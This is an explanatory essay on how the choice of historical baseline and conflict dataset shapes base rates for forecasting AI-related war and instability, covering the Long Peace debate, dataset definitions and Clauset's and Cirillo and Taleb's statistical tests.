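# How the choice of historical baseline affects forecasts of war and disorder caused by AI

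## What a historical baseline is and why 1945 is a common starting point

Forecasts of war and political breakdown usually start from a historical frequency. To estimate the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) leads to a war between great powers (the few states with the strongest military reach of their time) within ten years, a forecaster first has to estimate how often great powers fight one another without it. That estimate depends on which years the forecaster counts. *The Long Peace* (Siverson and Ward 2002) lists the wars since 1816 that had a major power on each side, using the list of major powers kept by the Correlates of War project, a long-running academic record of wars. Nine of these wars began between 1816 and 1945, about one every 14 years. Only one, the Korean War, began between 1946 and 2000.

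That gap remains in the forecast. If two forecasters both believe that AI doubles the yearly risk of such a war, but one starts from a risk of one in 50 and the other from one in 200, their forecasts will be one in 25 and one in 100, which still differ fourfold.

*Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 447 strategists and foresight specialists, conducted in late 2025 for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. More than 40 per cent foresaw another world war within ten years, and 58 per cent expected that by 2036 an AI system would match or exceed human beings at any cognitive task. The 40 per cent is the share of respondents who expect a war, not the probability of one. Whether those respondents are too gloomy depends on the historical period used for comparison, since the world had two such wars between 1914 and 1945 and has had none since.

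### Baseline, base rate and reference class

A historical baseline is the period whose event frequency a forecaster treats as normal, such as 1816 to 2000 or 1945 to the present. The base rate is how often an event happened in that period, per year or per case. *Revenge of the Experts* (Rao, 2026) uses a medical example. When a patient looks alarmingly pale, a good doctor first asks how often patients of similar age, blood pressure and history suffer the feared event. Analysts who predict war from troop movements alone skip that step and commit the base-rate fallacy, treating the most vivid facts as if they were all the evidence.

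A base rate also requires a reference class, the set of past cases that the forecaster judges similar enough to the current one. This choice matters as much as the choice of years. The 193 members of the United Nations form 18,528 pairs, and almost none of them fight in any given year. Even in 2025, Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) counted only eight conflicts between states, or roughly one pair in 2,300, and that was the most since its series began in 1946. Rao considers this base rate nearly useless because most pairs of countries have nothing to fight about, and it makes any warning look hysterical.

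Rao prefers to count only crises. The International Crisis Behavior project, a dataset that goes back to the end of the First World War, includes a case when leaders perceive a serious threat, have limited time to respond and see a real possibility of fighting. Of the crises since 1945, 17 per cent reached full-scale war and about a quarter more involved serious clashes. Crises that began with violence escalated to serious clashes or war about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for those that began with a non-violent military move such as a mobilisation.

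These figures suit an analyst who already has a crisis to assess. A ten-year forecast also needs the expected number of crises, because the expected number of wars is the number of crises multiplied by the share that end in war, and AI could change either. The figures are also limited to the postwar period, although the dataset starts a generation earlier, so a forecaster who chooses cases carefully still has to choose which years to include.

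Whether older data help a forecaster depends on whether the process that produces wars is stationary. The computer scientist Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, calls a model of war stationary when the rules that generate new wars do not change over time. Outcomes can still vary widely, as the throws of a die do while the odds stay fixed. If war is stationary, the forecaster should use the longest reliable record, because every year in it carries information about the same risk. If the rules changed at some date, the wars before it were generated by different rules.

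The frequency and size of wars have probably not followed one fixed pattern throughout history. Clauset told Nautilus that if the pattern of the past two centuries held indefinitely, the median wait for a war with a billion battle deaths would be 1,339 years, with a 95 per cent chance of one within 11,000 years. Human history is long enough to have contained such a war but did not, so the pattern must once have been different. One obvious reason is that the world's population reached a billion only around 1800. The open question is whether the pattern changed again within the last two centuries, particularly around 1945.

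### Different kinds of instability have different records

The term "AI-driven instability" covers war between states, state collapse, and disorder inside states, including the loss of democracy. No single base rate works for all of them.

Clauset studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, with a new war starting every 1.91 years on average. Civil wars were about three times as numerous, but Clauset left them out because they have different causes and include relatively few very large wars, so a combined count would be hard to interpret. Their timing may also differ. Clauset told Nautilus there is some evidence that civil wars have broken out more often since the fall of the Soviet Union, and that certain countries relapse into them after a period of peace. Someone forecasting civil war might therefore prefer a baseline starting in 1991 to one starting in 1945, and give more weight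 to a country's own recent past than to the world average.

Extending the baseline from 1945 back to 1816 adds more than a century of wars between states but very few cases of democratic breakdown, because there were few democracies before the twentieth century. The record of state collapse is also limited to states that existed at the time.

The choice of baseline affects forecasts even for a single country, such as Russia. In the survey by Aylward and colleagues, 36 per cent of respondents expected Russia to break up internally by 2036, through revolution, civil war or political disintegration. The Russian state has broken down twice since 1900, in 1917 and in 1991, and a count that starts in 1945 includes only the second breakdown. The first happened during a great-power war, so forecasters who estimate the risks of war and collapse separately and then add them will count cases like 1917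 twice.

### Why counts begin in 1945

Several changes began around the end of the Second World War. The United States used nuclear weapons in August 1945, and after the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, each side had to consider nuclear retaliation. The Charter of the United Nations, in force from October 1945, forbade members to use force against another state's territory. Decolonisation then changed which states could go to war. The United Nations had 51 members at its founding, and most of those that have joined since were once colonies or parts of larger states.

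Those who start in 1945 for these reasons are claiming that the rules of war changed. Graham Allison, a Harvard scholar of international security, put that claim strongly when he told Mecklin (2025), in *Harvard's Graham Allison on the second Trump administration*, that eighty years without a great-power war was "not natural". He credits the peace to people who had seen a second world war follow the first, expected a third within a generation, and built an international order to prevent it.

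Another reason for the date is the availability of data. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which records any armed conflict that involves a government and kills at least 25 people in battle in a year, at first covered only the period after the Cold War. *Armed Conflict 1946–2001* (Gleditsch et al., 2002) extended the series back to 1946 and counted 225 conflicts up to 2001. The Correlates of War datasets go back to the early nineteenth century, but they leave out wars with fewer than 1,000 battle deaths. Researchers who want to include smaller conflicts therefore tend to start in 1946. A series that starts then cannot show whether war changed in 1945, because it has no earlier data for comparison.

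The exact year is also disputed. Allison dates the peace from Japan's surrender, so he does not count the Korean War as a great-power war. The Correlates of War project classes China as a major power from 1950, and by that classification great powers fought each other in Korea until 1953. In *After the Hemoclysm*, Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel prefer 1950 as the dividing line, partly because they think the Korean War taught Washington and Moscow to limit their rivalry.

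### The Long Peace and the quarrel over it

In 1986 the historian John Lewis Gaddis gave the postwar period its best-known name, the Long Peace, because the leading powers, above all the United States and the Soviet Union, had not fought an all-out war directly against each other. Spagat and colleagues point out that the name is easy to misread. In the same article, Gaddis wrote of "a whole series of protracted and devastating limited wars" and found it astonishing that none of them had grown into a war between the superpowers. The peace was also largely a European and North American experience. *Wars since 1945. An Introduction* contrasts it with the experience of Koreans, Vietnamese, Afghans, Angolans and many other peoples who suffered wars during the Cold War.

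Scholars disagree about what the Long Peace means for the future. Some believe war has become rarer because the world changed. The political scientist John Mueller argues that people have gradually come to see war as a stupid way to settle disputes, and the psychologist Steven Pinker reports declines in every form of violence he could analyse. Sceptics reply that the world may have been lucky. In *Reasons for Skepticism, Part II*, Braumoeller objects that almost none of the data analyses behind the decline-of-war thesis account for chance. Even if the underlying rate of war is constant, some decades will be quiet and others bloody, so researchers need to know how large those swings normally are before they can interpret a quiet period as a change.

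Gaddis also spoke of luck, but in a different sense. History News Network's *The Myth of the Liberal Order* quotes him as writing that the postwar nations "lucked into" a system of international relations that served the cause of order. On that view, they were lucky to acquire a system that lowered the risk of war. Sceptics use the word to mean a run of good outcomes while the risk stayed the same, which does not make war any less likely in future. Unlike the sceptics' view, Gaddis's gives forecasters a reason to count from 1945, for as long as the system lasts.

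Researchers disagree even about how surprising the Long Peace is. In 1991 the political scientist Jack Levy calculated from the previous five centuries that the chance of 44 years without war among the great powers was about 0.005. Siverson and Ward looked instead at each pair of major powers since 1816 and found that roughly a third of their time at peace belonged to unbroken runs of 42 years. Starting the Long Peace in 1953 raised the figure to 43 per cent, and a looser rule about when a state counts as a major power raised it to slightly above half.

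The two results measure different things. Levy asked about all the great powers staying at peace together, which is much harder than one pair staying at peace. Siverson and Ward's shares are calculated over years of peace only, which raises them. Their stronger point is that an average of 19.9 pairs of major powers could have fought from 1871 to 1913, against 11.8 from 1947 to 2000. By that measure the peace before 1914 was more remarkable than the later one, and it ended in the First World War.

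### How a baseline misleads

A baseline can be too short to include the kind of war being forecast. If such a war has a constant 1 per cent chance of occurring each year, an 80-year record has about a 45 per cent chance of containing none, and a forecaster who took the base rate directly from that empty record would put the risk at zero. A short record that happens to include one or two rare wars would instead make them look common. Large wars are so infrequent that 80 years of records provide little evidence of whether their frequency has changed. Clauset told Nautilus that the relative quiet would have to last another 100 to 140 years before the statistics alone could show a change, while Braumoeller, in Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?*, put the wait at 70 to 75 years.

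A longer record includes years when different rules applied. Most of the wars on Siverson and Ward's list took place before anyone had a nuclear weapon, and if those weapons deter war, a count from 1816 makes the present look more dangerous than it is. But the postwar rules can lapse too. Allison told Mecklin that the postwar order was fragile, that the taboo on using nuclear weapons was just a convention, and that the order was under great pressure before Donald Trump returned to office. If that order decays, or if AI weakens whatever has kept the great powers from fighting each other, a forecast based on a count from 1945 will be too low.

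A baseline can also be misleading if it begins or ends at an unusual moment. Clauset counted large wars between states, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, by the year in which they began. There was one every 2.7 years between 1914 and 1939, and one every 12.8 years between 1940 and 2003. The dividing line falls just after the Second World War began, so the deadliest war in the data counts only toward the earlier period. Over the whole period from 1823, the rate is about one every 7.5 years.

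Starting in the nineteenth century has a similar problem. Spagat and colleagues describe a "starting-point bias" in the Correlates of War data, which nominally begin in 1816, just after the Napoleonic Wars. Leaving those wars out makes the years before 1945 look calmer than they were, so any later decline is harder to see. They instead use Project Mars, the political scientist Jason Lyall's dataset of conventional wars, which begins in 1800. It includes the Napoleonic Wars but still leaves out the French Revolutionary Wars and the Seven Years' War.

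Forecasters at two earlier dates would have gone wrong in opposite directions. In 1913, someone who counted from 1871 would have found no war between two European great powers in more than forty years and expected peace to last, a year before the First World War began. In 1945, someone who counted from 1914 would have found two world wars in 31 years and expected another by the 1970s. *The Doctrine of Tranquility*, a 1980s editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine, recalled how reasonable confidence in peace had seemed in 1910 and warned against a similar mood in its own decade. There has been no third world war so far, so both the 1945 forecast and the editorial's warning have proved too pessimistic.

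## What the conflict datasets count and when they begin

The choice of war dataset can reverse the effect of lengthening a forecast's baseline. In *The Decline of Conventional War*, the economist Michael Spagat (2023) compared the Correlates of War data with Lyall's Project Mars. Wars broke out most often in the nineteenth century in Project Mars, but least often then in the Correlates of War data. Project Mars lists 252 wars from 1800 to 2011, about 1.2 a year, and only 49 of them, about 0.8 a year, began after 1950. Extending a postwar baseline back to 1800 therefore raises the base rate of war by about half with Project Mars, but lowers it with the Correlates of War data.

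### Correlates of War, from 1816

J. David Singer and Melvin Small, who started the Correlates of War (COW) project, defined war as sustained combat between organised armed forces that kills at least 1,000 people. Sarkees's *The COW Typology of War* gives the current threshold as 1,000 battle-related deaths within twelve months, counting all sides together. The count includes soldiers who die of wounds or disease in the war zone but excludes civilians. The figures are rough, since sources on the same war can differ by a factor of two or three. Where historians give only a combined figure for killed and wounded, the project assumes three wounded for every soldier killed, a ratio drawn from nineteenth-century wars.

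The record begins on 1 January 1816 because Singer and Small thought the end of the Napoleonic Wars had created a new kind of international system. Choosing 1945 as the starting point also means assuming that the rules of war changed. The first of the 95 interstate wars that Clauset studied is the Franco-Spanish War of 1823. Spagat and colleagues name nine earlier wars that began after 1815 but are missing from the interstate list, including the Greek War of Independence and the Third Maratha War in India.

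Most of these omissions follow from the project's definition of a state. According to the Correlates of War Project's *State System Membership List Codebook* (2024), a country counted as a state before 1920 only if it had more than 500,000 people and hosted diplomatic missions from both Britain and France. The founders had planned to check whether most governments recognised a country, but found that the majority followed Britain and France. From 1920, membership of the League of Nations or later the United Nations was enough.

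The rule excluded many of the peoples whom Britain and France were conquering. Spagat and colleagues count 38 interstate wars in the data between 1816 and 1913. Sixteen were between European countries, twelve were between a European country and a non-European one, and ten had no European participant. None took place in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa, and China does not appear until 1884, after both Opium Wars.

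The project keeps separate lists for wars between a state and an outside group, wars inside states and wars between non-state groups. The American, Russian, Spanish and Chinese civil wars are on the list of wars inside states. But the early rules undercounted colonial wars. Singer and Small counted one only if the state's own forces lost 1,000 dead a year, and ignored losses on the other side, which "often went uncounted or unrecorded". A campaign that killed 20,000 Africans and 300 Europeans would not have qualified. Sarkees writes that the number of colonial wars listed rose significantly after the project decided in 1997 to count the dead on both sides.

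Other researchers have tried to correct the list. Tanisha Fazal's *State Membership in the International System* also includes countries that had signed treaties of alliance, commerce or navigation with Britain or France. Kristian Gleditsch's *A Revised List of Wars Between and Within Independent States, 1816-2002* (2004) adds wars to match a broader list of independent states. Noonan and Teorell's *The Historical Conflict Dataset (HCD) v1.0* (2023) merges several war lists for 1816 to 1945 to cover more of the non-Western world, but keeps the threshold of 1,000 battle deaths.

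The recognition rule matters more for forecasts of war in general than for forecasts of great-power war. It excludes a large part of the nineteenth century's fighting, but no wars between great powers, because all the great powers of that century met it. The count of great-power wars is far more sensitive to the starting date, which excludes the Napoleonic Wars.

### Project Mars, from 1800

Lyall dropped the recognition rule. Project Mars includes any war in which the military organisations of two or more belligerents fight each other directly and at least 500 people die on the battlefield over the whole war. According to Our World in Data's *How major sources collect data on conflicts and conflict deaths*, the main combatants must also have differentiated militaries and fight along clear front lines. Project Mars counts only combatants who die in the fighting and gives a low and a high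 estimate for each war. More than 100 researchers, working in adversarial teams, consulted at least ten good sources for each estimate and read material in 21 languages.

The Correlates of War interstate list has 95 wars and Project Mars has 252. Spagat and colleagues attribute most of the increase to Project Mars having no recognition rule. The differences are mostly in the nineteenth century. Of the 20 deadliest wars that Project Mars includes and the Correlates of War list omits, half were in the nineteenth century and only three were after 1950. In the Correlates of War data, yearly battle deaths in the nineteenth century are just under a third of the post-1950 figure, compared with more than two-thirds in Project Mars.

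Project Mars is a weaker guide to disorder inside states, because its definition excludes guerrilla wars without front lines and massacres of civilians. Spagat and colleagues limit their conclusions to conventional war for that reason, though they know of no purely unconventional war with enough battle deaths to rank among the ten largest. The series also ends in 2011, before Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

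### Uppsala and Oslo, from 1946

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) include much smaller conflicts, with a threshold of 25 deaths in a year. A border clash with 30 dead and a war with 90,000 dead each add one to the total. Uppsala also records non-state conflict, such as fighting between drug cartels, and one-sided violence, in which a government or armed group kills civilians.

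The conflict count goes back to 1946, but Uppsala's death figures begin in 1989. PRIO compiled a separate series of deaths for 1946 to 2008. Both death series include civilians killed in the fighting and exclude deaths from hunger and disease. When Uppsala's researchers find several plausible figures and no source is clearly more reliable, they use the lowest, so their totals are more likely to be too low than too high.

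Uppsala's headline figure is the number of conflicts active in a given year, so the war between Russia and Ukraine counts again every year it continues. Our World in Data's *How different measures capture how common and deadly conflicts are* (2023) separates this measure from the number of new conflicts. A forecaster who wants the yearly chance of a new war needs the number of new conflicts, because adding up active conflicts each year would count a ten-year war ten times.

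### Catalogues that reach further back

Jack Levy's list begins in 1495 and includes only wars in which at least one great power fought. The political scientist Joshua Goldstein, who used it to study long cycles of war, counts 119 such wars, 64 of which had great powers on both sides. The list ends in 1975, so wars between great powers averaged about one every seven and a half years, nearly twice the rate that Siverson and Ward's list gives for 1816 to 1945. Even a baseline that starts in 1816 may therefore be calm compared with the three centuries before it. Goldstein notes that after 1815 Levy's data are essentially the Correlates of War data, so agreement between the two for that period is not independent confirmation.

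Peter Brecke's Conflict Catalog covers 1400 to 2000 and includes violent political conflicts of every kind that killed at least 32 people in a year. Its death totals include soldiers and civilians. *Notes on five sources of the world conflict death rate since 1989* (Our World in Data, 2018) quotes Brecke's admission that the estimates vary in how far they include deaths from disease and starvation. Our World in Data recommends the catalog for studying more than 500 years of conflict, provided the user accepts lower data quality.

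Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb compiled the longest record. *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2020) reports that it covers the years 60 to 2015 and that the data are unpublished, so other researchers cannot check them. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), Cirillo and Taleb acknowledge that old figures can be unreliable. For example, historians long estimated the death toll of a Chinese rebellion from a fall in the population recorded by tax censuses, but part of that fall may reflect a loss of surveyors and tax collectors.

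The analysis in Taleb's book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) concentrates on conflicts with more than 50,000 deaths, which leaves out most of the wars in the other datasets. It also splits any conflict longer than 25 years into two or more, so the Thirty Years' War becomes two events. Fagan and colleagues note that wars can also be combined. Historians could treat the Japanese invasion of Manchuria in 1931 as a separate war, as part of the Second World War, or as one phase of a single conflict that also includes the First. Each choice gives a different number of wars and a different size for the largest.

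| Dataset | Years | Smallest conflict included | Deaths counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cirillo and Taleb | 60–2015 | Mainly above 50,000 deaths | Historians' estimates, civilians included |
| Brecke's Conflict Catalog | 1400–2000 | 32 deaths in a year | Soldiers and civilians; disease and hunger in some cases |
| Levy | 1495–1975 | 1,000 battle deaths, with a great power involved | Soldiers |
| Project Mars | 1800–2011 | 500 battle deaths over the whole war | Soldiers killed in fighting |
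| Correlates of War, interstate | 1816–2010 | 1,000 battle deaths in twelve months | Soldiers, including deaths from wounds and disease |
| Uppsala and PRIO | 1946–2025 | 25 deaths in a year | Soldiers and civilians killed in fighting |

### The Taiping rebellion

The Taiping rebellion, a religious uprising against China's Qing dynasty from 1850 to 1864, is an extreme example of how far death counts can differ. The Correlates of War list of interstate wars excludes it because the Taiping side was not a recognised state. Project Mars counts roughly 100,000 soldiers killed in action. Fagan and colleagues found about 111,000 battle deaths in the Correlates of War files (26,000 on the government side, 85,000 Taipings and 25 British). The Correlates of War figures cover only the later phase, when foreign forces took part, and the files list deaths in the first phase as unknown.

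Historians who count all deaths usually put the toll at about 20 million, about 200 times the Project Mars figure. Fagan and colleagues cite other estimates of 10, 30 and 70 million, and note that battle deaths are hard to separate from deaths caused by famine, disease and other rebellions at the time. The rebellion ranks as a fairly large nineteenth-century war by battle deaths, but as one of the worst disasters in recorded history by total deaths.

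Fagan and colleagues chose battle deaths for their analysis because researchers can define them more consistently. That choice makes sense for measuring how often and how intensely armies fight, but battle deaths are a poor basis for estimating how many people would die if AI contributed to the collapse of a large state, because most of the victims might die outside battle.

### Absolute and per-capita counts

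Researchers who agree on a death toll still have to decide whether to compare wars by the number of people killed or by the share of the population killed. The Correlates of War dataset counts 16.6 million battle deaths in the Second World War, when the world had about 2.3 billion people. A war that killed the same share of today's 8.2 billion would cause nearly 60 million battle deaths.

Clauset uses absolute numbers and argues that dividing by world population assumes every person on earth adds equally and independently to the violence of any war, so that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen proportionally more violent. There is little evidence that wars grow in proportion to population. Because world population has grown so much in 200 years, dividing by it also nearly always makes violence appear to decline, even if wars have stayed the same in absolute terms.

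Clauset objects, for similar reasons, to dividing the number of wars by the number of pairs of countries that could fight. The founding members of the United Nations formed 1,275 pairs, while today's members form 18,528. If the number of wars had stayed constant, the rate per pair would have fallen by more than 90 per cent.

Spagat and colleagues defend per-capita figures by comparison with homicide. In 2018 India had more than twelve times as many homicides as El Salvador, but its homicide rate was less than a sixteenth as high. Both facts are useful, and deaths per 100,000 people roughly measure a randomly chosen person's risk of dying in battle. Our World in Data adds that far more people could die in a war now than a century ago, and a death rate takes that into account. Clauset accepts that per-capita figures are useful, but not that they show how the process that produces wars has changed.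 Fagan and colleagues analyzed both the number of deaths and the death rate, partly because a falling rate is little comfort if the number of dead stays high.

Lewis Fry Richardson, the British scientist who pioneered the statistical study of war, took a position between absolute and per-capita counting. As Spagat and colleagues explain, his model held the human tendency towards war constant and predicted that the number of wars would grow with world population raised to the power of 0.57. Absolute counting amounts to a power of zero, meaning no growth, and per-capita counting to a power of one. World population has more than tripled since 1950, so Richardson's model would predict nearly twice as many wars today if people were as warlike as they were then.

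Whether to use absolute deaths or deaths per capita depends partly on what is being forecast. A forecaster estimating the chance of a war that kills ten million people can start from absolute numbers, but one estimating the chance of a war that kills a tenth of humanity needs deaths as a share of population. Per-capita counting also makes the choice of baseline matter more, because it makes older wars larger relative to recent ones. If the Taiping rebellion killed 20 million people out of about 1.2 billion, the same share of today's population would be more than 130 million.

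### Better medicine and fewer deaths

Fazal (2014) argues in *Dead Wrong?* that battle deaths have declined partly because preventive medicine, battlefield care, evacuation and protective equipment have greatly improved a wounded soldier's chance of survival. War has therefore become less fatal but not necessarily less frequent. The argument rests on data that Fazal collected on the ratio of wounded to killed, along with medical research and interviews with physicians.

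Better medical care affects counts of war most in datasets with a fixed threshold for battle deaths. Fazal pointed out on Good Authority, a political science site, that a conflict with 1,000 battle deaths in 1820 probably produced far fewer total casualties than one with 1,000 battle deaths today. Suppose a war has 4,000 casualties, counting both killed and wounded. If three soldiers are wounded for each one killed, 1,000 die and the war enters the Correlates of War list. If better care raises the ratio to nine to one, only 400 die and the same war is left out. When only casualty figures exist, the project assumes three wounded for each death, which has the opposite effect in modern wars because it overstates deaths.

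Spagat and colleagues accept that the effect exists, at least for rich countries, but draw a different conclusion. In their view, the decline in war deaths is real, even though part of it comes from the effort that armies and doctors put into saving lives. They compare it to the decline in maternal mortality, which is also real and came largely from better technology and organisation.

They add that Project Mars leaves out deaths from disease, which used to be far more common. American forces lost more people to infectious disease than to the enemy in every war before the Second World War, so counting only deaths in action understates how much deadlier war used to be for soldiers. This applies less clearly to the Correlates of War data, which by Sarkees's definition include soldiers who died of disease, although Spagat and colleagues treat the two death measures as apparently identical.

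Fazal's objection therefore matters more for forecasts of how often wars begin than of how many people they kill. If some recent wars are missing from the Correlates of War list because better medical care kept deaths below 1,000, a postwar base rate taken from that list is too low. Project Mars and Uppsala use lower thresholds, which reduce the problem but don't remove it. A war between great powers would probably pass any of these thresholds, so counting the missing wars would hardly change forecasts of such a war.

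### What a record since 1946 means

Uppsala University counted 65 state-based conflicts in 2025, six more than in any earlier year of the series. Eight were between states. The 65 conflicts took place in 35 countries, because some countries had several at once, including five in Myanmar. Uppsala also counted about 244,600 deaths from organised violence. *Conflict Trends* (Rustad 2026), PRIO's annual summary of the Uppsala data, divides these into about 153,000 in state-based conflicts, 14,500 in non-state conflicts and 76,500 from one-sided violence, mostly in Sudan.

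These figures will probably change. Davies, Pettersson and Sollenberg first put the deaths for 2024 at almost 160,000, but a year later Uppsala's figure for 2024 was about 187,000. According to DW, 2025 was the third deadliest year since the end of the Cold War, after 1994 and 2021, though Uppsala may still revise the figures behind that ranking.

*Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (Bartlett, 2026) reported the 2025 record for NPR. The data behind the headline begin in 1946, so the record means only that no other year since then had more conflicts. It does not show that 1938 or 1890 had fewer, or that 2025 was close to the level of the world wars. The Second World War caused about 2.8 million battle deaths a year by the Correlates of War count, roughly 18 times the 2025 figure for state-based conflicts, although the 2025 figure also includes civilians killed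 in the fighting.

Whether 2025 set a record also depends on the threshold. Thirteen of the 65 conflicts killed at least 1,000 people in battle, the most since 1992, which had at least as many. Of the eight conflicts between states, only the war between Russia and Ukraine, with at least 94,700 deaths, clearly passed the Correlates of War threshold of 1,000 dead soldiers. That war began before 2025, so it would not appear under 2025 in a list of wars by starting year.

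Bartlett's list also includes two conflicts with Yemen's Houthi movement, one against Israel and one against the United States and Britain. Uppsala counts these as conflicts between states only because it treats the Houthis, who hold Yemen's capital but whom few governments recognise, as the Yemeni side. Because there are many more countries now, eight conflicts in 2025 amount to a lower rate per pair of countries than a single conflict among the United Nations' 51 founding members would have in 1945.

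Longer series can show whether large wars were more common before 1946, as Levy's and Lyall's lists suggest they were. They cannot place 2025 in a longer ranking, because Brecke's catalogue ends in 2000, the Correlates of War interstate list in 2010 and Project Mars in 2011. They also miss many small conflicts. The Correlates of War and Project Mars thresholds exclude most of Uppsala's 65 conflicts. Brecke's threshold of 32 deaths is close to Uppsala's 25, but for earlier centuries the catalogue depends on whether anyone wrote the deaths down, and a skirmish that killed 40 people in 1650 is much less likely to have left a record than one in 2025. Counts of small conflicts would therefore tend to rise towards the present even if the true number had stayed the same.

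## Tests that compare the postwar years with an unchanging world

The lists that reach back before 1946 suggest that large wars used to be more common, but the lower count since then could be luck. To see how easily luck could produce it, researchers simulate many histories with a model in which the risk of war never changes, then check how often those histories contain a period as quiet as the one since 1945.

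### Richardson's model

Most of this work builds on Richardson's study of the wars of 1820 to 1945. He argued that wars start at a constant average rate, a pattern called a Poisson process, so a new war is as likely in the year after the last one began as it is after ten years without a new one. Among the 95 interstate wars that Clauset studied, the time from the start of one war to the start of the next ranged from 0 to 18 years.

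Richardson also argued that the sizes of wars follow a power law, meaning that the probability that a war kills x people is proportional to x^−α, at least above some minimum size. The exponent α sets how quickly wars become rarer as they get bigger. Clauset estimated it at 1.53 for the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths.

If Pr(x) falls as x^−1.53, the share of wars larger than x falls as x^−0.53, so a tenfold increase in size multiplies the share by 10^−0.53, or about 0.3. This means that about 30 per cent of the wars that kill 10,000 soldiers go on to kill 100,000, and about 30 per cent of those go on to kill a million, with no size at which wars typically stop growing.

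With an exponent α near 1.5, wars ten times larger are about 0.3 times as common, so each tenfold increase in size adds about three times as many deaths as the previous one. The total therefore has no limit, and the average is mathematically infinite, as it is for any α below 2. In a real sample, the average depends mostly on the largest war, and a new record can change it drastically, however many wars the sample includes. The median interstate war since 1823 killed 7,900 soldiers, and the Second World War killed more than 2,000 times as many.

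Clauset illustrates this with people's heights. If the heights of Americans followed a power law but kept their real average of 1.7 metres, 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone who met these people one at a time might see only tiny people for a long while and conclude that everyone was small. Similarly, a long run of small wars is an unreliable guide to the size of the next one.

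The model fits the 95 wars, though it fits their sizes better than their timing. To test the fit, Clauset drew artificial samples from the fitted model and counted how many matched it as poorly as the real wars did, or worse. The share was 78 per cent for sizes and 13 per cent for timing. Researchers who use this test usually reject a model at 10 per cent or below.

### Clauset's simulated histories

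To compare the postwar years with an unchanging world, Clauset simulated histories that kept the real starting year of each of the 95 wars but drew each war's size at random from the 95 real sizes, allowing repeats. One simulated history might have a war as deadly as the Second World War in the 1860s, and another might have no war that deadly. Clauset then counted how large wars accumulated, using the same threshold as before of 26,625 battle deaths, which marks off the deadliest quarter of wars.

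| Period | Large wars begun | Average gap | Chance that a simulated history has a similar spell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years | not tested |
| 1914–1939 | 10 | 2.7 years | 0.11 |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years | 0.62 |

Well over half of the simulated histories contained a 64-year period with five or fewer large wars, even though the risk of war in them never changed. Periods as violent as 1914 to 1939 were less common, but not rare enough for Clauset to call the violence of those years exceptional. In the same model, the chance of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War is 0.43 per century, or about one such war every 161 years.

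Clauset then extended the simulations beyond 2003 to find when the postwar pattern would become statistically significant, which usually means that an unchanging world would produce it less than 5 per cent of the time. If large wars kept occurring once every 12.8 years, that would take about another century, which is the basis of the 100 to 140 years that Clauset gave Nautilus. If there were no large wars at all after 2003, the pattern would reach significance only a few decades sooner.

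The simulation's design makes a change hard to detect. It keeps the real starting years of the wars, so it can reveal a change in their sizes but not in how often they begin. Clauset told Nautilus that a separate comparison of the rate of new wars also showed no change. The simulation's pool of war sizes includes the postwar wars, so its "unchanging" world is an average of the violent years and the quiet ones.

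The figure of 0.62 is the chance of finding a quiet spell anywhere in 181 years, and the chance of finding one specifically in the decades after the Second World War is much lower. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) counts 38 interstate wars since 1946 in the Correlates of War data. If each had a one-in-four chance of being large, the chance that five or fewer were large is about 0.06, close to the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. That figure is too low, because people start the count in 1946 knowing that the following decades were quiet. A fair answer lies between 0.06 and 0.62, depending on how strong the reasons were for expecting a change in 1945 without knowing what followed.

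Clauset has no explanation for why the statistics of war should have stayed stable while population, technology and the number of states changed so much. Clauset does suggest that leaders and coalitions shape particular wars but have less influence on the long-run pattern, because the international system is spread out and keeps changing (quoted in University of Colorado Boulder, 2018). Another possibility is that regional changes cancelled out in the global total, since Europe became more peaceful after 1945 while wars became more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. A constant global rate would then be a poor guide to the risk of war between the great powers, because it would combine a risk that fell with others that rose.

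### Gaps between the deadliest conflicts

Cirillo and Taleb tested the same idea on a much longer record. For *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, they collected 565 conflicts with more than 3,000 deaths each, including civil wars and some mass killings by dictatorships. Conflicts with at least 5 million deaths came 93 years apart on average, and the gaps differed from that average by 114 years on average. When they wrote, about sixty years had passed without such a conflict. If such conflicts occur at a constant rate of one every 93 years, the chance of a gap of sixty years or more is about 52 per cent.

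The result depends partly on how deaths are counted. When Cirillo and Taleb scaled each death toll to today's world population, many older conflicts passed 5 million deaths, and the average gap between conflicts of that size fell to 35 years. With that average, a gap of at least sixty years has about an 18 per cent chance, so the recent peace would be somewhat unusual, but luck could easily produce it.

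The gaps between conflicts in the whole 2,000-year record vary more than a constant rate would predict. They average 93 years, so a Poisson process would give a typical deviation of about 68 years, but the observed figure is 114. Missing records could explain some of the difference, since historians know far less about the early centuries. Cirillo and Taleb therefore tested the timing of conflicts only from 1500 onwards. For conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths, they found that the gaps matched a constant rate and that the length of one gap did not help to predict the next. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb and Cirillo call such gaps memoryless, meaning that a long peace makes a large war neither more nor less likely in the following year.

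They also found that past averages understate how deadly conflicts are. The fitted curve implies an infinite average, but the true average must be finite because no war can kill more people than are alive. They therefore capped deaths at the world population and estimated the average from the fitted curve instead of from the observed deaths. For conflicts that killed the equivalent of at least 145,000 people today, the observed average was about 18 million deaths and the estimated one about 37 million. The estimate is higher because most samples are too short to include the worst conflicts that the curve allows. A longer baseline reduces this underestimate but does not remove it.

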